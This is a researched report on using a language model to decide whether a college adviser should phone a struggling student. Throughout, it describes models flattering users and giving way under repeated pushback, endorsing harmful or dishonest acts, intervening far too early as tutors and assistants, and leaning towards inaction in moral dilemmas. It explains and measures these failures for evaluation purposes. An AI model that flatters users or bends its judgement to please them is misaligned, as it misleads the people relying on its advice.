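Two studies of how reasoning affects confidence used different measures and got different results. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, measured stated confidence. They found reasoning models better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons, and attributed this to exploring alternatives and backtracking. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) measured token probabilities, which mean little after step-by-step reasoning, and found that reasoning before answering made models more confident, especially when they were wrong. Reasoning that explores alternatives may therefore make stated confidence more accurate, even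 though arguing for one side inflates it.

For the college, this points towards asking for evidence on both sides before the decision. The staff could add these lines to the question about Dana:

> List the facts in the record that suggest she needs a call and those that suggest she doesn't. Copy the entry that supports each one. Then give the most plausible explanation of the record that would mean nobody needs to phone her. Only then choose "contact", "no contact" or "can't decide".

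The copied entries let the adviser check each fact in seconds. The explanation that would make a call unnecessary might be a timetable clash, which the adviser could look up before phoning. When the staff then ask for the percentage in a new conversation, they should leave these arguments out.

Asking for reasons first will change some decisions, so the corrected percentages from last year's replies will no longer apply and the staff will have to work them out again. If they only want reasons to check, they can ask for the decision first, which leaves most decisions as they were. Requiring a case against phoning could also make the model miss students who need a call, so when the staff test the new wording on old records, they should count the students it misses as well as the unneeded calls.

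## Keeping the user's opinion out of the model's answer

The questions about Dana so far have included her record but not the adviser's opinion of it. In practice, people rarely leave their opinion out of a question, because they have usually formed one already.

An adviser might state that view at the start ("I think she needs a call, do you agree?") or hint at it after the model has recommended no contact ("Are you sure?"). Sometimes the adviser has already acted and wants approval ("I've booked her in for Thursday. That makes sense, doesn't it?"). The adviser can also express the same view with more or less certainty. *SWAY* (2026), a method for measuring sycophancy, adds to each case a sentence in which the user thinks something is "maybe" or "probably" so, or is "certain" of it.

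A user's opinion may do more damage if it comes before the model's answer. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions, and found sycophancy in 58% of cases. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the rate was 61.75% when the user objected before the model answered, and lower when the objection came afterwards. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they overstate how often the objection did harm.

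A user's opinion can affect the answer even if they gave it in an earlier conversation, because some chat products carry over memories. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone uses a model. An adviser who has spent a week complaining to a chatbot that the college neglects its first-years may influence its answer about Dana before mentioning her.

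### Why training rewards agreement

Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. This method may reward sounding sure, and it also rewards agreement if people tend to choose replies that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in choices Anthropic had collected. They described each pair of replies by 23 features, including whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people preferred. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

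An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 fits this explanation. It made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), an article from the podcast network TWiT, says that OpenAI blamed several changes that together weakened a safeguard against sycophancy. One of them was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

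More recent work suggests that preferences are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human choices, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also examined other stages of training. On its internal measure of sycophancy, some collections of worked examples in mathematics and code, which models learn to imitate, scored higher than one of the collections of preference pairs. This is surprising, and it's not clear what in those examples would teach a model to agree.

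### How a model can be both overconfident and easily moved

A tendency to agree doesn't easily explain why models also cling to their own mistakes. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the two tendencies. The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told it what a second model had answered and how often that model was right. They had invented the second model, so they could choose its answer and its accuracy. They also varied whether the first model could see its own earlier answer or only "xx" in its place.

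Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. In an easier task, it changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its right answer with a wrong one, but only 8.8% of the time when they had left the right one in place, so copying doesn't explain why the model changed its answer less often when it could see it.

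The model also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. Let *p* be its confidence in its first answer and *a* the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. With two possible answers, Bayes' rule says the confidence should become

$$p'=\frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

This is below one half only when *p* is less than *a*, so the model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. If a model is 75% sure and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees, its confidence should drop to 67% and it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched more often than not after contrary advice from such an adviser, unless its confidence had been above about 92%. This threshold was still about 77% when the adviser was right only 50% of the time. On average, contrary advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.6 times the correct amount,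 while supporting advice changed it by only 1.1 times the correct amount.

The table compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with the ideal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence using calibrated token probabilities.

| What the model saw | Difference from ideal confidence |
|---|---|
| Its own answer, no advice | 21 points too high |
| Its own answer, contrary advice | 9 points too high |
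| No earlier answer, no advice | 0 points |
| No earlier answer, contrary advice | 30 points too low |

The same model is overconfident until someone objects, and then it gives way too readily. In an ordinary chat, where its earlier answer stays visible, the two errors partly cancel out. GPT-4o also showed both effects. The contrary advice was attributed to another model, so a learned habit of pleasing users is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Simple deference also wouldn't explain why the model gave roughly the right weight to advice that supported its answer.

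The college's staff ask for the confidence figure in a new conversation because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They need to leave out both the model's earlier answer and the adviser's objection. If they remove only the answer, they recreate the last row of the table, where Kumaran and colleagues saw the model abandon its first answer 85% of the time.

### A sentence of confidence or doubt

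Words can also change a model's decision without supporting either option. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied models that could either answer a question themselves or call a tool, such as a web search. Using a tool for a problem the model can solve alone is much like calling a student who is doing fine. The researchers let each model reason about a problem, then added one of two sentences to the end of its reasoning: "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could then keep reasoning before it chose.

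Nine open models each worked on two sets of questions, giving 18 combinations of model and question set with about 1,000 problems each. In all 18, the model called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt. The increase ranged from 1.3 to 66.5 percentage points, with a median of 20.6. For two larger models accessed through commercial services, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the rate of tool calls changed by 53 to 70 points.

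The extra tool calls mostly didn't go to the problems that needed them. The researchers had each model try every problem without the tool, then counted a changed decision as appropriate if the model now called the tool for a problem it had failed or answered directly one it had solved. In the median combination, 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, only 2 points more than if the same number of changes had been made on randomly chosen problems. Without any inserted sentence, the models' tool calls did match their need for help to some extent. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they called the tool more often on problems they had failed without it than on problems they had solved.

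A few combinations did better. Qwen3-4B's changes on one set of questions were 18.8 points better than random, while Gemma4-E2B's on the same set were 7.9 points worse. The results also call for caution about experimental method, because a neutral sentence ("This is the answer I arrived at") usually had little effect but cut Qwen3-32B's tool calls on one set by 31 points.

These sentences, like the ones Okcu and colleagues planted, appeared in the model's own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an adviser writing "I'm not sure about this one". Saxena and Upadhyay did compare first-person sentences with ones attributed to an expert, and the first-person version had at least as large an effect in 16 of the 18 combinations. They also distinguish how far decisions move from whether the right ones move, which is useful for opinions too.

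### Asking for approval

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice in which people described something they had done or planned to do. They compared the models' replies with ones that people had written, mostly on Reddit. GPT-4o labelled each reply as explicitly endorsing the person's action, explicitly not endorsing it, or taking no clear position.

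The paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, by which it means percentage points. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025), among the replies that took a clear position, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%. The models therefore endorsed people's actions more than twice as often, and the gap of about 48 points matches the *Science* paper's figure for this set of requests.

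Most replies took no clear position, so these shares exclude them. Across all replies, humans explicitly endorsed the action in 12% and the models in an average of 25%. The difference in disapproval is larger. Humans objected in 19% of replies, while no model objected in more than about 7%. For the adviser who has already booked Dana in, the main risk may be that the model never mentions a good reason to cancel.

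The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer wrong. On statements that mentioned harmful or dishonest acts, such as a plan to claim that late documents had been sent earlier, they endorsed the act in 47% of replies that took a position. These results show a lot of approval but don't establish its cause. The models could be favouring whoever is asking, or they could have the different fault of being lenient with everybody, including the other person in the quarrel.

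The approval affected people's judgement. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, those with the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Two further experiments, with another 1,605 people and invented conflicts, found larger effects in the same direction.

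Without a neutral version, the results can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. But people rated the approving replies better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep it agreeable.

### Repeated pushback and newer models

A model that resists one objection may give in after several. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University found that enough pushback can get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. TWiT describes a preprint by members of the same group in which another AI played a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Models had given in during more of the conversations by the later checkpoints. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

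Some models agree with a user's false claims far more often than others. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. The share of responses that affirmed the statement ranged from 0.08% to 12.3% across the models, and some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

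The TWiT presenter Mikah Sargent tried GPT-6 in November 2026. It kept answering that Canberra is the capital of Australia through three increasingly irritated messages from him, and that 51 isn't prime through another three. Sargent then invented a conflict in which Alex cancels on Jordan's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to finish some work. He described it to GPT-6 in two separate chats, once as Alex and once as Jordan. GPT-6 blamed Alex both times, so it didn't favour the person asking. The endorsement figures don't include this check of presenting the same conflict from both sides.

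But when Sargent, as Alex, objected twice without adding any facts about the dinner, the verdict softened until Alex was "only slightly" more in the wrong. This is only one conversation, but a count of reversed verdicts would have missed the change. *SPINE* (2026) measures both softening and reversal. A simulated user keeps pressing a false belief, and Claude Sonnet 5 rates how strongly the tested model holds its position in each reply, on a scale from 0 to 4. It separately records whether the tested model has asserted the falsehood outright.

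Recent models also do worse on less factual matters. *FIGS* (2026) tested assistants in long conversations and found sycophancy rates of 38–42% for the DeepSeek family, 67–72% for Gemini and 57–64% for GLM. Whether Dana needs a call is a matter of judgment, more like the birthday dinner question than the one about the capital of Australia, so a model's firmness about facts should give the college little reassurance.

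### Putting the same case three ways

The college can measure the effect of an opinion on its own decisions by submitting the same record three times, in separate conversations, changing only the stated opinion. The first version has no opinion, the second adds "I think this student needs a call", and the third adds "I don't think this student needs a call". SWAY uses the same design, with a user who is certain of one verdict and then of the opposite one.

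Suppose the staff do this with 200 old records whose outcomes they know. To compare confidence across versions, they convert each reply into a chance of need. The results might look like this:

| Version | Contact recommended, of 40 who needed it | Contact recommended, of 160 who did not | Average stated chance of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 35 | 70 | 50% |
| Adviser in favour | 38 | 112 | 70% |
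| Adviser against | 24 | 30 | 33% |

The adviser's favourable opinion adds 42 unneeded interventions and prevents three missed needs. The unfavourable one removes 40 unneeded interventions but adds 11 missed needs. If a missed need is four times as bad as an unneeded intervention, the total loss is 90 with no opinion, 120 with the adviser in favour and 94 with the adviser against. The unfavourable opinion changes at least 51 decisions but raises the loss by only four, so comparing losses alone could hide how much it affects the model's answers.

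Some of these changes could happen by chance or because any extra sentence affects the answer. The staff should therefore run the neutral version twice and count how many decisions change between runs. They should also run a version with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I'm reading this record on Monday morning". These checks are needed because a neutral sentence moved Qwen3-32B by 31 points, and in research mentioned in Scientific American, changes of pronoun and tone were enough to flip models' moral verdicts.

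Next, the staff can check whether the right decisions changed. If all the changes followed the opinion, the favourable version changed 45 replies from "no contact" to "contact", and three of those students (7%) needed a call. In the neutral version, 5 of the 95 students marked "no contact" (5%) needed one, so picking 45 of them at random would have done nearly as well. The unfavourable version did better. Of the 51 recommendations it withdrew, 40 (78%) were unneeded, compared with 67% if it had withdrawn them at random.

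### How much an opinion should count

How much an adviser's opinion should move the model depends on how much more often advisers hold that opinion about students who need contact than about students who don't:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(\text{opinion}\mid\text{need})}{P(\text{opinion}\mid\text{no need})}$$

Here *p* is the chance of need before hearing the opinion and *p′* the chance afterwards. Suppose last year's notes show that advisers thought a call was needed for 54% of the students who turned out to need one and for 44% of those who didn't. The ratio is 1.23, so the opinion should raise Dana's chance from 40% to 45%. In the first section, the adviser's bad feeling raised the model's estimate from 40% to 90%. That increase would be justified only if advisers had the feeling 13.5 times as often about students in need as about other students, and hunches are unlikely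 to be that accurate.

The same calculation works for all 200 records. If advisers who didn't think a call was needed count as being against it, their ratio is 46/56, or 0.82. Given the mix of replies from the college's model, the justified averages would be about 53% with the adviser in favour and 46% with the adviser against. The model's actual averages were 70% and 33%, so sycophancy accounted for roughly 17 points of the 20-point rise and 13 points of the 17-point fall.

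The ratio is easy to overestimate because an adviser who became worried by reading the same attendance figures as the model adds no new information, even if such worries often prove right. The staff should compare students with similar records, so that the ratio reflects only what the advisers knew from other sources. If there are few such students, the ratio will be very uncertain.

It also helps to add a fourth version of a few records, with a new fact that should change the estimate, such as the student having talked about leaving. If a model's estimate barely changes in any version, the model is failing to use the information people give it rather than resisting sycophancy.

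### Removing the opinion without training models to disagree

The easiest remedy is to ask the model before giving it an opinion. The college could generate the prompt from the student's record, in a new conversation with memory switched off, so that the adviser types nothing. But Dana's record includes notes from her teachers, and if one of them wrote "worrying student", that is an opinion too. The staff can ask teachers to record only what they saw, such as three missed seminars.

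The adviser can still use their knowledge. Once the model has given its figure, they can apply the ratio by hand and raise Dana's figure from 40% to 45%. This gives the opinion the weight that last year's notes support, whereas the model might not discount it properly if it were left in the prompt.

Other remedies change how the opinion appears. TWiT suggests telling the story in the third person, which may reduce any favouritism towards the person asking. It probably won't remove the opinion's influence, since the contrary advice that Gemma overweighted came from a third party. Asking for the case against the adviser's view can reveal useful points, but the model may argue that case persuasively only because it was asked to. A cooler tone is unlikely to be enough either. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, approving replies affected people's judgement about as much when they were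 machine-like as when they were warm. In another, it made no difference whether people thought a human or an AI had written the replies.

Developers can try to train sycophancy out of a model, but penalizing agreement would be a crude way to do it. Preferred replies often agree with the user because the user is right, and some of the changes that Fanous and colleagues counted as sycophantic were corrections. A model trained never to change its answers would also keep its wrong ones. It might also become unpleasant to talk to, which is why *FIGS* scores sycophancy separately from faults such as a detached reply to someone who has described painful feelings.

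A model that habitually disagrees with the user depends on the user's opinion as much as one that habitually agrees. The disapproving version of GPT-4o in the study of personal conflicts was told to treat the user's conduct as unjustified whatever the user had done, so its verdicts carried no information about who was right. In the college's test, a contrary model would recommend fewer calls when the adviser was in favour and more when the adviser was against. An adviser who noticed this could get either answer by claiming to believe the opposite.

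It would be better to train the model to shift its confidence by the right amount. That requires cases in which the developer knows how reliable the opinion is. The experiment with latitudes shows one way to make them. The developer states the adviser's accuracy, calculates the correct change in confidence, and scores the model on how far it misses in either direction. Real advisers don't come with a stated accuracy, so it's unclear how well such training would carry over to Dana's case.

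## Measuring how often the model steps in without need

Even without the adviser's opinion in the prompt, the model recommended contact for 70 of the 160 students in the old records who didn't need it. That test ran the model once on each record. A college would probably run it every week, so the college also needs to know how many students the model interrupts over a whole term, and how early.

### A test in which the model can wait

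The staff start with old records that show what the college knew in each week of the term. Most should belong to students who needed no help. With only 50 such students, a measured 10% rate of unneeded contact is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and with 500 it is uncertain by less than 3 points. Some of these students' records should look worrying, as Dana's did, because it proves little if the model leaves a student with perfect attendance alone.

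The staff settle the reference standard before they run the model, so that its replies can't influence them. They then show it week one of a record and let it choose "wait" or "contact". If it waits, they add week two, and they continue until it chooses "contact" or the term ends. They report the share of students without a need whom the model contacted, the share in need whom it never contacted, and how far into the term it acted. A combined score could hide a serious fault, because a model that contacts everyone in week one misses nobody and is never late, yet it also contacts every student without a need.

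Small weekly error rates add up. If a model has a probability *q* of recommending an unneeded contact each week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in *n* weeks is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* = 0.05 and a term of 12 weeks, that is 46%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the model would tend to pick the same students repeatedly, but it would still be well above 5%. Published rates can be per moment or per case, which aren't comparable.

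Being able to check again later also changes when the model should act. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of needing contact in week three, *C* is still 1 and *M* is still 4. If this is the only chance to act, the adviser should call, with an expected loss of 0.7 as before. But suppose next week's record will show whether the student needs contact, and waiting a week adds a loss of 0.5 if they do. Waiting then has an expected loss of only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A model that ignores the chance to check again will step in too early, even if its probabilities are right.

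### Tutors that speak after one line

Teo and colleagues applied this kind of test to tutoring. They used 1,500 problems, split equally among mathematics, debugging code and word puzzles. The simulated student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote out its reasoning and solved 43% of the problems. Four other models acted as teachers. Each teacher had the solution and saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send a message, but it could send only one message per problem. The student then continued from that point.

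Fifty characters is less than a line of text. In one puzzle, a list of words changes step by step from "BEETROOT" to "YOURSELF", and the answer is "be true to yourself". The student had only begun to describe the list when GPT-5.2 told it to read the first and last words aloud, and then gave it the answer.

On average, the teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems, 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. The table shows these unneeded interventions by subject.

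| Teacher | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 96% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 74% | 26% |

Across all subjects and teachers, the teachers interrupted on about 78% of the problems the student would have solved and about 98% of those it would have failed, so they responded only slightly to need. Gemini 3 Flash was much more selective in mathematics, where it interrupted on 13% of the problems the student would have solved and about 94% of those it would have failed. It usually read about 760 characters before interrupting. In debugging, however, it interrupted 74% of the successful attempts.

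The teachers behaved very differently when they saw the whole attempt and its result before deciding, stepping in on 54% of the problems and on under 3% of those the student had solved. This suggests that they didn't think a successful student needed help, and that most of the unneeded interventions came from acting before they knew the result. It doesn't show that they could have predicted the result. The reference standard for needing help depends mostly on whether the student succeeded, and nobody can give the college's model that information about Dana in week six.

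Stepping in early turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of the episodes with an intervention and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. About 38% of the interventions were on problems the student would have solved, so roughly one in seven of those led to a wrong answer. Some of these errors may be due to chance, because the student's answers vary from run to run and the experiment had no comparison in which the student carried on without a message. When the teachers knew the result, the net gain rose from 20 percentage points to 30, and only 1.2% of answers went from right to wrong.

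The student also learned less than its number of corrected answers would suggest, because the messages often gave the solution away. In debugging, the net gain was 24 points when the student had to answer immediately after the message and 17 points when it could keep reasoning. On new problems that required the same skill, seeing the teacher's help changed the student's accuracy by between −4 and +4 points, depending on the subject, which is no reliable improvement. This may not matter to someone who just wants working code, but it matters when the goal is to teach.

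Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the puzzles. The half who saw the reasoning piece by piece intervened in 74% of episodes, typically 74% of the way through the reasoning. On the same puzzles, the models intervened in 94% of episodes, typically 24% of the way through. On the six puzzles that the student would have solved without help, people intervened 37% of the time and the models 72%.

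When shown the full attempt and its result, the models never intervened on those six puzzles, but people still intervened 40% of the time. Four of these 12 human interventions praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a faulty step. Scoring by outcome counts all of them as unneeded, which seems harsh. The comparison is also uneven because people had to stop and type a message to intervene, while the models had to say after every piece of the attempt whether they would intervene. People may have held back partly because they were reluctant to type.

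The small pieces of text don't explain the early interventions, at least for GPT-5.2 on debugging. It still spoke after the first piece when the pieces were 300 characters long, when the student was a stronger model, and when the prompt told it to intervene "only if truly necessary". Other features of the test could matter more: knowing the solution may make the teacher quicker to interrupt, and having only one chance to speak could encourage either haste or patience. The simulated student can't lose confidence, get bored or become more persistent over a term, so the experiment leaves out much of the harm and good that an interruption can do to a person.

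### Diaries and computer screens

Similar results come from assistants that decide for themselves when to act. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested models that read a user's incoming messages and update the user's diary. At each step the model could add, change or delete events, or do nothing. A model wrote the 1,249 chats from scripts that specified the correct diary at every step, so scoring the timing didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what would be helpful.

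The middle column of the table shows the paper's "false detection rate", counted per step, and the right-hand column shows 100% minus the rate of missed needs.

| Who kept the diary | Acted when no change was needed | Acted when a change was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 96.6% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 48.1% | 77.4% |
| People | 0% | 98.4% |

Nearly all the models had more false triggers than missed needs. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3 32B were also more likely to change the diary when it needed no change than when it did, so their decisions to act were worse than random. This may be because many of the chats contain plans that don't involve the user or failed attempts to arrange something, and a model that reacts to any talk of plans would change the diary every time. GPT-5.1 had the lowest false detection rate, at 24.0%.

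DeepSeek-V3.2's error rates depended heavily on the prompt. Encouraging it to be proactive cut its missed needs from 21.9% to 1.4%, but it still acted at 97% of the steps that needed nothing. Requiring it to reason about whether a response was necessary reduced both kinds of error, cutting false triggers to 26.5% and missed needs to 8.5%. Li and colleagues also give the false-trigger rate as 40.8%, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

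A model can step in at the right moment and still take the wrong action. When a user wrote that he would no longer attend an event, GPT-5.1 removed him from the list of participants but left the event in his diary. The model kept the whole diary correct in only 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for people.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real computer work, which is less tidy than scripted chats. The recordings cover more than 500 hours of volunteers, mostly students, working at their own computers, with a screenshot every second. The paper counts a moment as needing help if the user turned to a language model, and compares these moments with similar ones when the user didn't. The tested models saw the preceding five minutes of activity and decided whether to offer help.

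When asked directly, the six models offered help at 81% to 97% of the moments when users had sought it, but only 51% to 61% of their offers came at such moments. These figures imply that users needed help at about half of the test moments. They also imply that DeepSeek-V3.2, the most accurate model, offered help at about 52% of the moments when users didn't need it, and Qwen3-VL-Plus at about 91%.

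People usually need help less often than that. If only one moment in ten needed help, and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept offering it at the same rates in moments with and without a need, the share of its offers that were needed would fall from 61% to 15%. It might do better on ordinary moments, though, because Tang and colleagues chose moments without a need that were hard to tell from moments with one.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of needs that DeepSeek-V3.2 caught from 81% to 87%, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 94% to 17%. In one case, a user was browsing with several tabs open. A model that answered directly said the user needed no help, but with step-by-step reasoning it suggested that the user might be suffering from information overload and offered help.

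After training on 741 examples of real behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B still offered help in about 87% of the cases where it was needed, and the share of its offers that were needed rose from 55% to 71%. Training on the same number of synthetic examples raised that share only to 58%. If the college can train its own model, last year's scored records might be useful as training examples too.

This reference standard probably overcounts unneeded offers, because people often need help without asking for it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used the optional explanations. In the paper's own experiment, 32 people answered factual questions while sensors tracked their mouse movements and skin conductance. A classifier fitted to each person used these signals to decide when a language model should offer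 an explanation.

Timing help to signs of difficulty raised the share of right answers from 41% to 62% and cut missed needs from 50.9% to 22.9%. Participants also rated the system as more efficient and dependable than versions that timed their help at random or contrary to those signs. An assistant that always waited for a request would have missed much of this benefit. Struggling students may not ask for an adviser either, so the college shouldn't assume that a student who never asked for help didn't need it.

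### The cost of a false alarm

An unneeded offer does harm beyond the time it takes to dismiss. Tang and colleagues cite research by Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) on the effort people need to resume a task and recover its context after an interruption. They also cite a 2008 study by Mark and colleagues, whose title lists "more speed and stress" as the effects of interrupted work. People can finish on time and still be worse off, so measuring only whether the work gets done would miss some of the harm.

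Too many false alarms can also make people ignore the true ones or switch the system off, which is known as alert fatigue. With *C* = 1 and *M* = 4, following all 525 of the college model's recommendations, 350 of them unneeded, gave a total loss of 450. Suppose that after weeks of unneeded calls the adviser stops trusting the list and phones only half the people on it, chosen roughly at random. The unneeded calls fall to 175, but the missed needs rise from 25 to about 112, and the total loss rises to 625.

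The extra loss of 175 comes from students whom the model correctly identified but nobody called. If the college spreads that loss across the 350 false alarms that wore out the adviser, each false alarm adds another 0.5 to the loss. That raises *C* to 1.5 and the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.27. The right adjustment depends on how the adviser reacts, which the college can track by recording how many recommendations the adviser follows each week.

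### Moral dilemmas

Models sometimes favour inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first of the paper's four studies gave the models and 285 people 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or allow an assisted suicide. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias.

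The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both tendencies appeared again with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and with everyday problems adapted from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues report in their preprint that GPT-4o was the exception and didn't tend to answer "no".

The last study suggests that training is a cause. A version of Llama 3.1 tuned as a chatbot had both biases, but neither appeared in the version without that tuning or in one tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that judging models by how much people like their answers isn't enough to detect these biases. It may even encourage them, if people prefer a chatbot that avoids recommending anything drastic.

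A model that advises against acting might do so because it prefers the outcome of not acting. To rule this out, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each dilemma in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and is with a friend who knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver should stop the friend.

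Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Whatever the outcome, answering "no" both times means leaving things as they are, and answering "yes" both times means interfering. The table shows how often seven of the 13 tested models gave each of these last two pairs of answers, over 218 dilemmas.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times |
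|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Most of these models leaned towards inaction, but Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly leaned towards action. The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers chose cases on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. On a random sample from the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave double "no" answers 8.3% of the time, and Grok 4.3 did so 5.1% of the time.

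The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no", since "no" means leaving things alone in both versions. GPT-4o, the model that Cheung and colleagues found free of that habit, has the lowest rate in the table, so the habit may account for part of the other models' rates. The wording and order of options can also affect the results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, conclude from their own tests that earlier findings about models' moral judgements are unreliable.

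Thinking before answering reduced the bias but pushed some answers too far the other way. Across eight models, step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14% but raised the rate of double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking for a tentative answer, then the case against it, then a final answer made the bias worse, with 40% double "no" answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer early may then rationalise its bias towards inaction. This is another reason for the college to ask for evidence on both sides before asking for any decision about Dana, rather than challenging the decision afterwards.

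The college can use the same paired design. In one version of the prompt, nobody has planned to phone Dana. In the other, an adviser is due to phone her on Thursday, she doesn't know about it, and cancelling would have no drawbacks. The evidence about Dana is identical, so the recommendation should be too. Offering "call" and "no call" as the answers, instead of "yes" and "no", prevents any preference for the word "no" from affecting the result. A model that recommends "no call" when nothing is planned and "call" when one is due favours leaving things as they are. The reverse pattern would show a lean towards intervening, regardless of what Dana needs.

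### Which way a model is likely to lean

The two groups of findings mostly come from different models, but differences between models don't seem to fully explain the contrast. DeepSeek's models stepped in too often as tutors and as diary keepers, yet DeepSeek Chat chose inaction far more often than action in the moral dilemmas. The setting probably matters, although none of these studies tested the same model on the same case both as a request for help and as a moral dilemma.

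The settings differ in several ways that could make models lean toward acting as tutors or assistants and against acting in the dilemmas. A tutor or assistant can show that it is doing its job only by sending a message. Sending one also seems harmless, as recommending Headspace did when users asked for an app. In the dilemmas, acting might mean reporting a colleague or ending a life, and chatbot training discourages advice that could make the model responsible for harm. A tutor also has more chances to act, since it can interrupt at each of 20 pieces of reasoning, while a dilemma calls for a single answer.

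A model in a helpful role can still intervene too little. ChatGPT Health, which is meant to give health advice, missed about half of the clear emergencies in the study described earlier. But an adviser's phone call is more like a tutor's hint than a moral dilemma, so the college should expect unneeded calls to be the larger problem. If the college also asks the model whether to suspend a student or tell someone's parents, the model could intervene too little, and it might miss many needed interventions even if it recommends few unneeded ones. The staff should measure both errors separately for each kind of decision.

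## Instructing the model to hold back by default

A college that expects too many unneeded calls can give the model a conservative-default instruction, which tells it to recommend nothing, or to abstain, unless a stated condition holds. The instruction takes a few minutes to write, but its effect depends heavily on the condition and how the staff word it.

### What the instruction can contain

A prompt can use any of these on its own or combine them:

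| Kind of instruction | Possible wording for the college |
|---|---|
| General plea | Recommend a call only if it is truly necessary. |
| Base rate | About 20% of first-year students need a call. |
| Criteria for each action | Recommend a call if the student has failed a module or missed an assessment without explanation. |
| Examples | Several past records with the right decision for each, including some students who needed nothing. |
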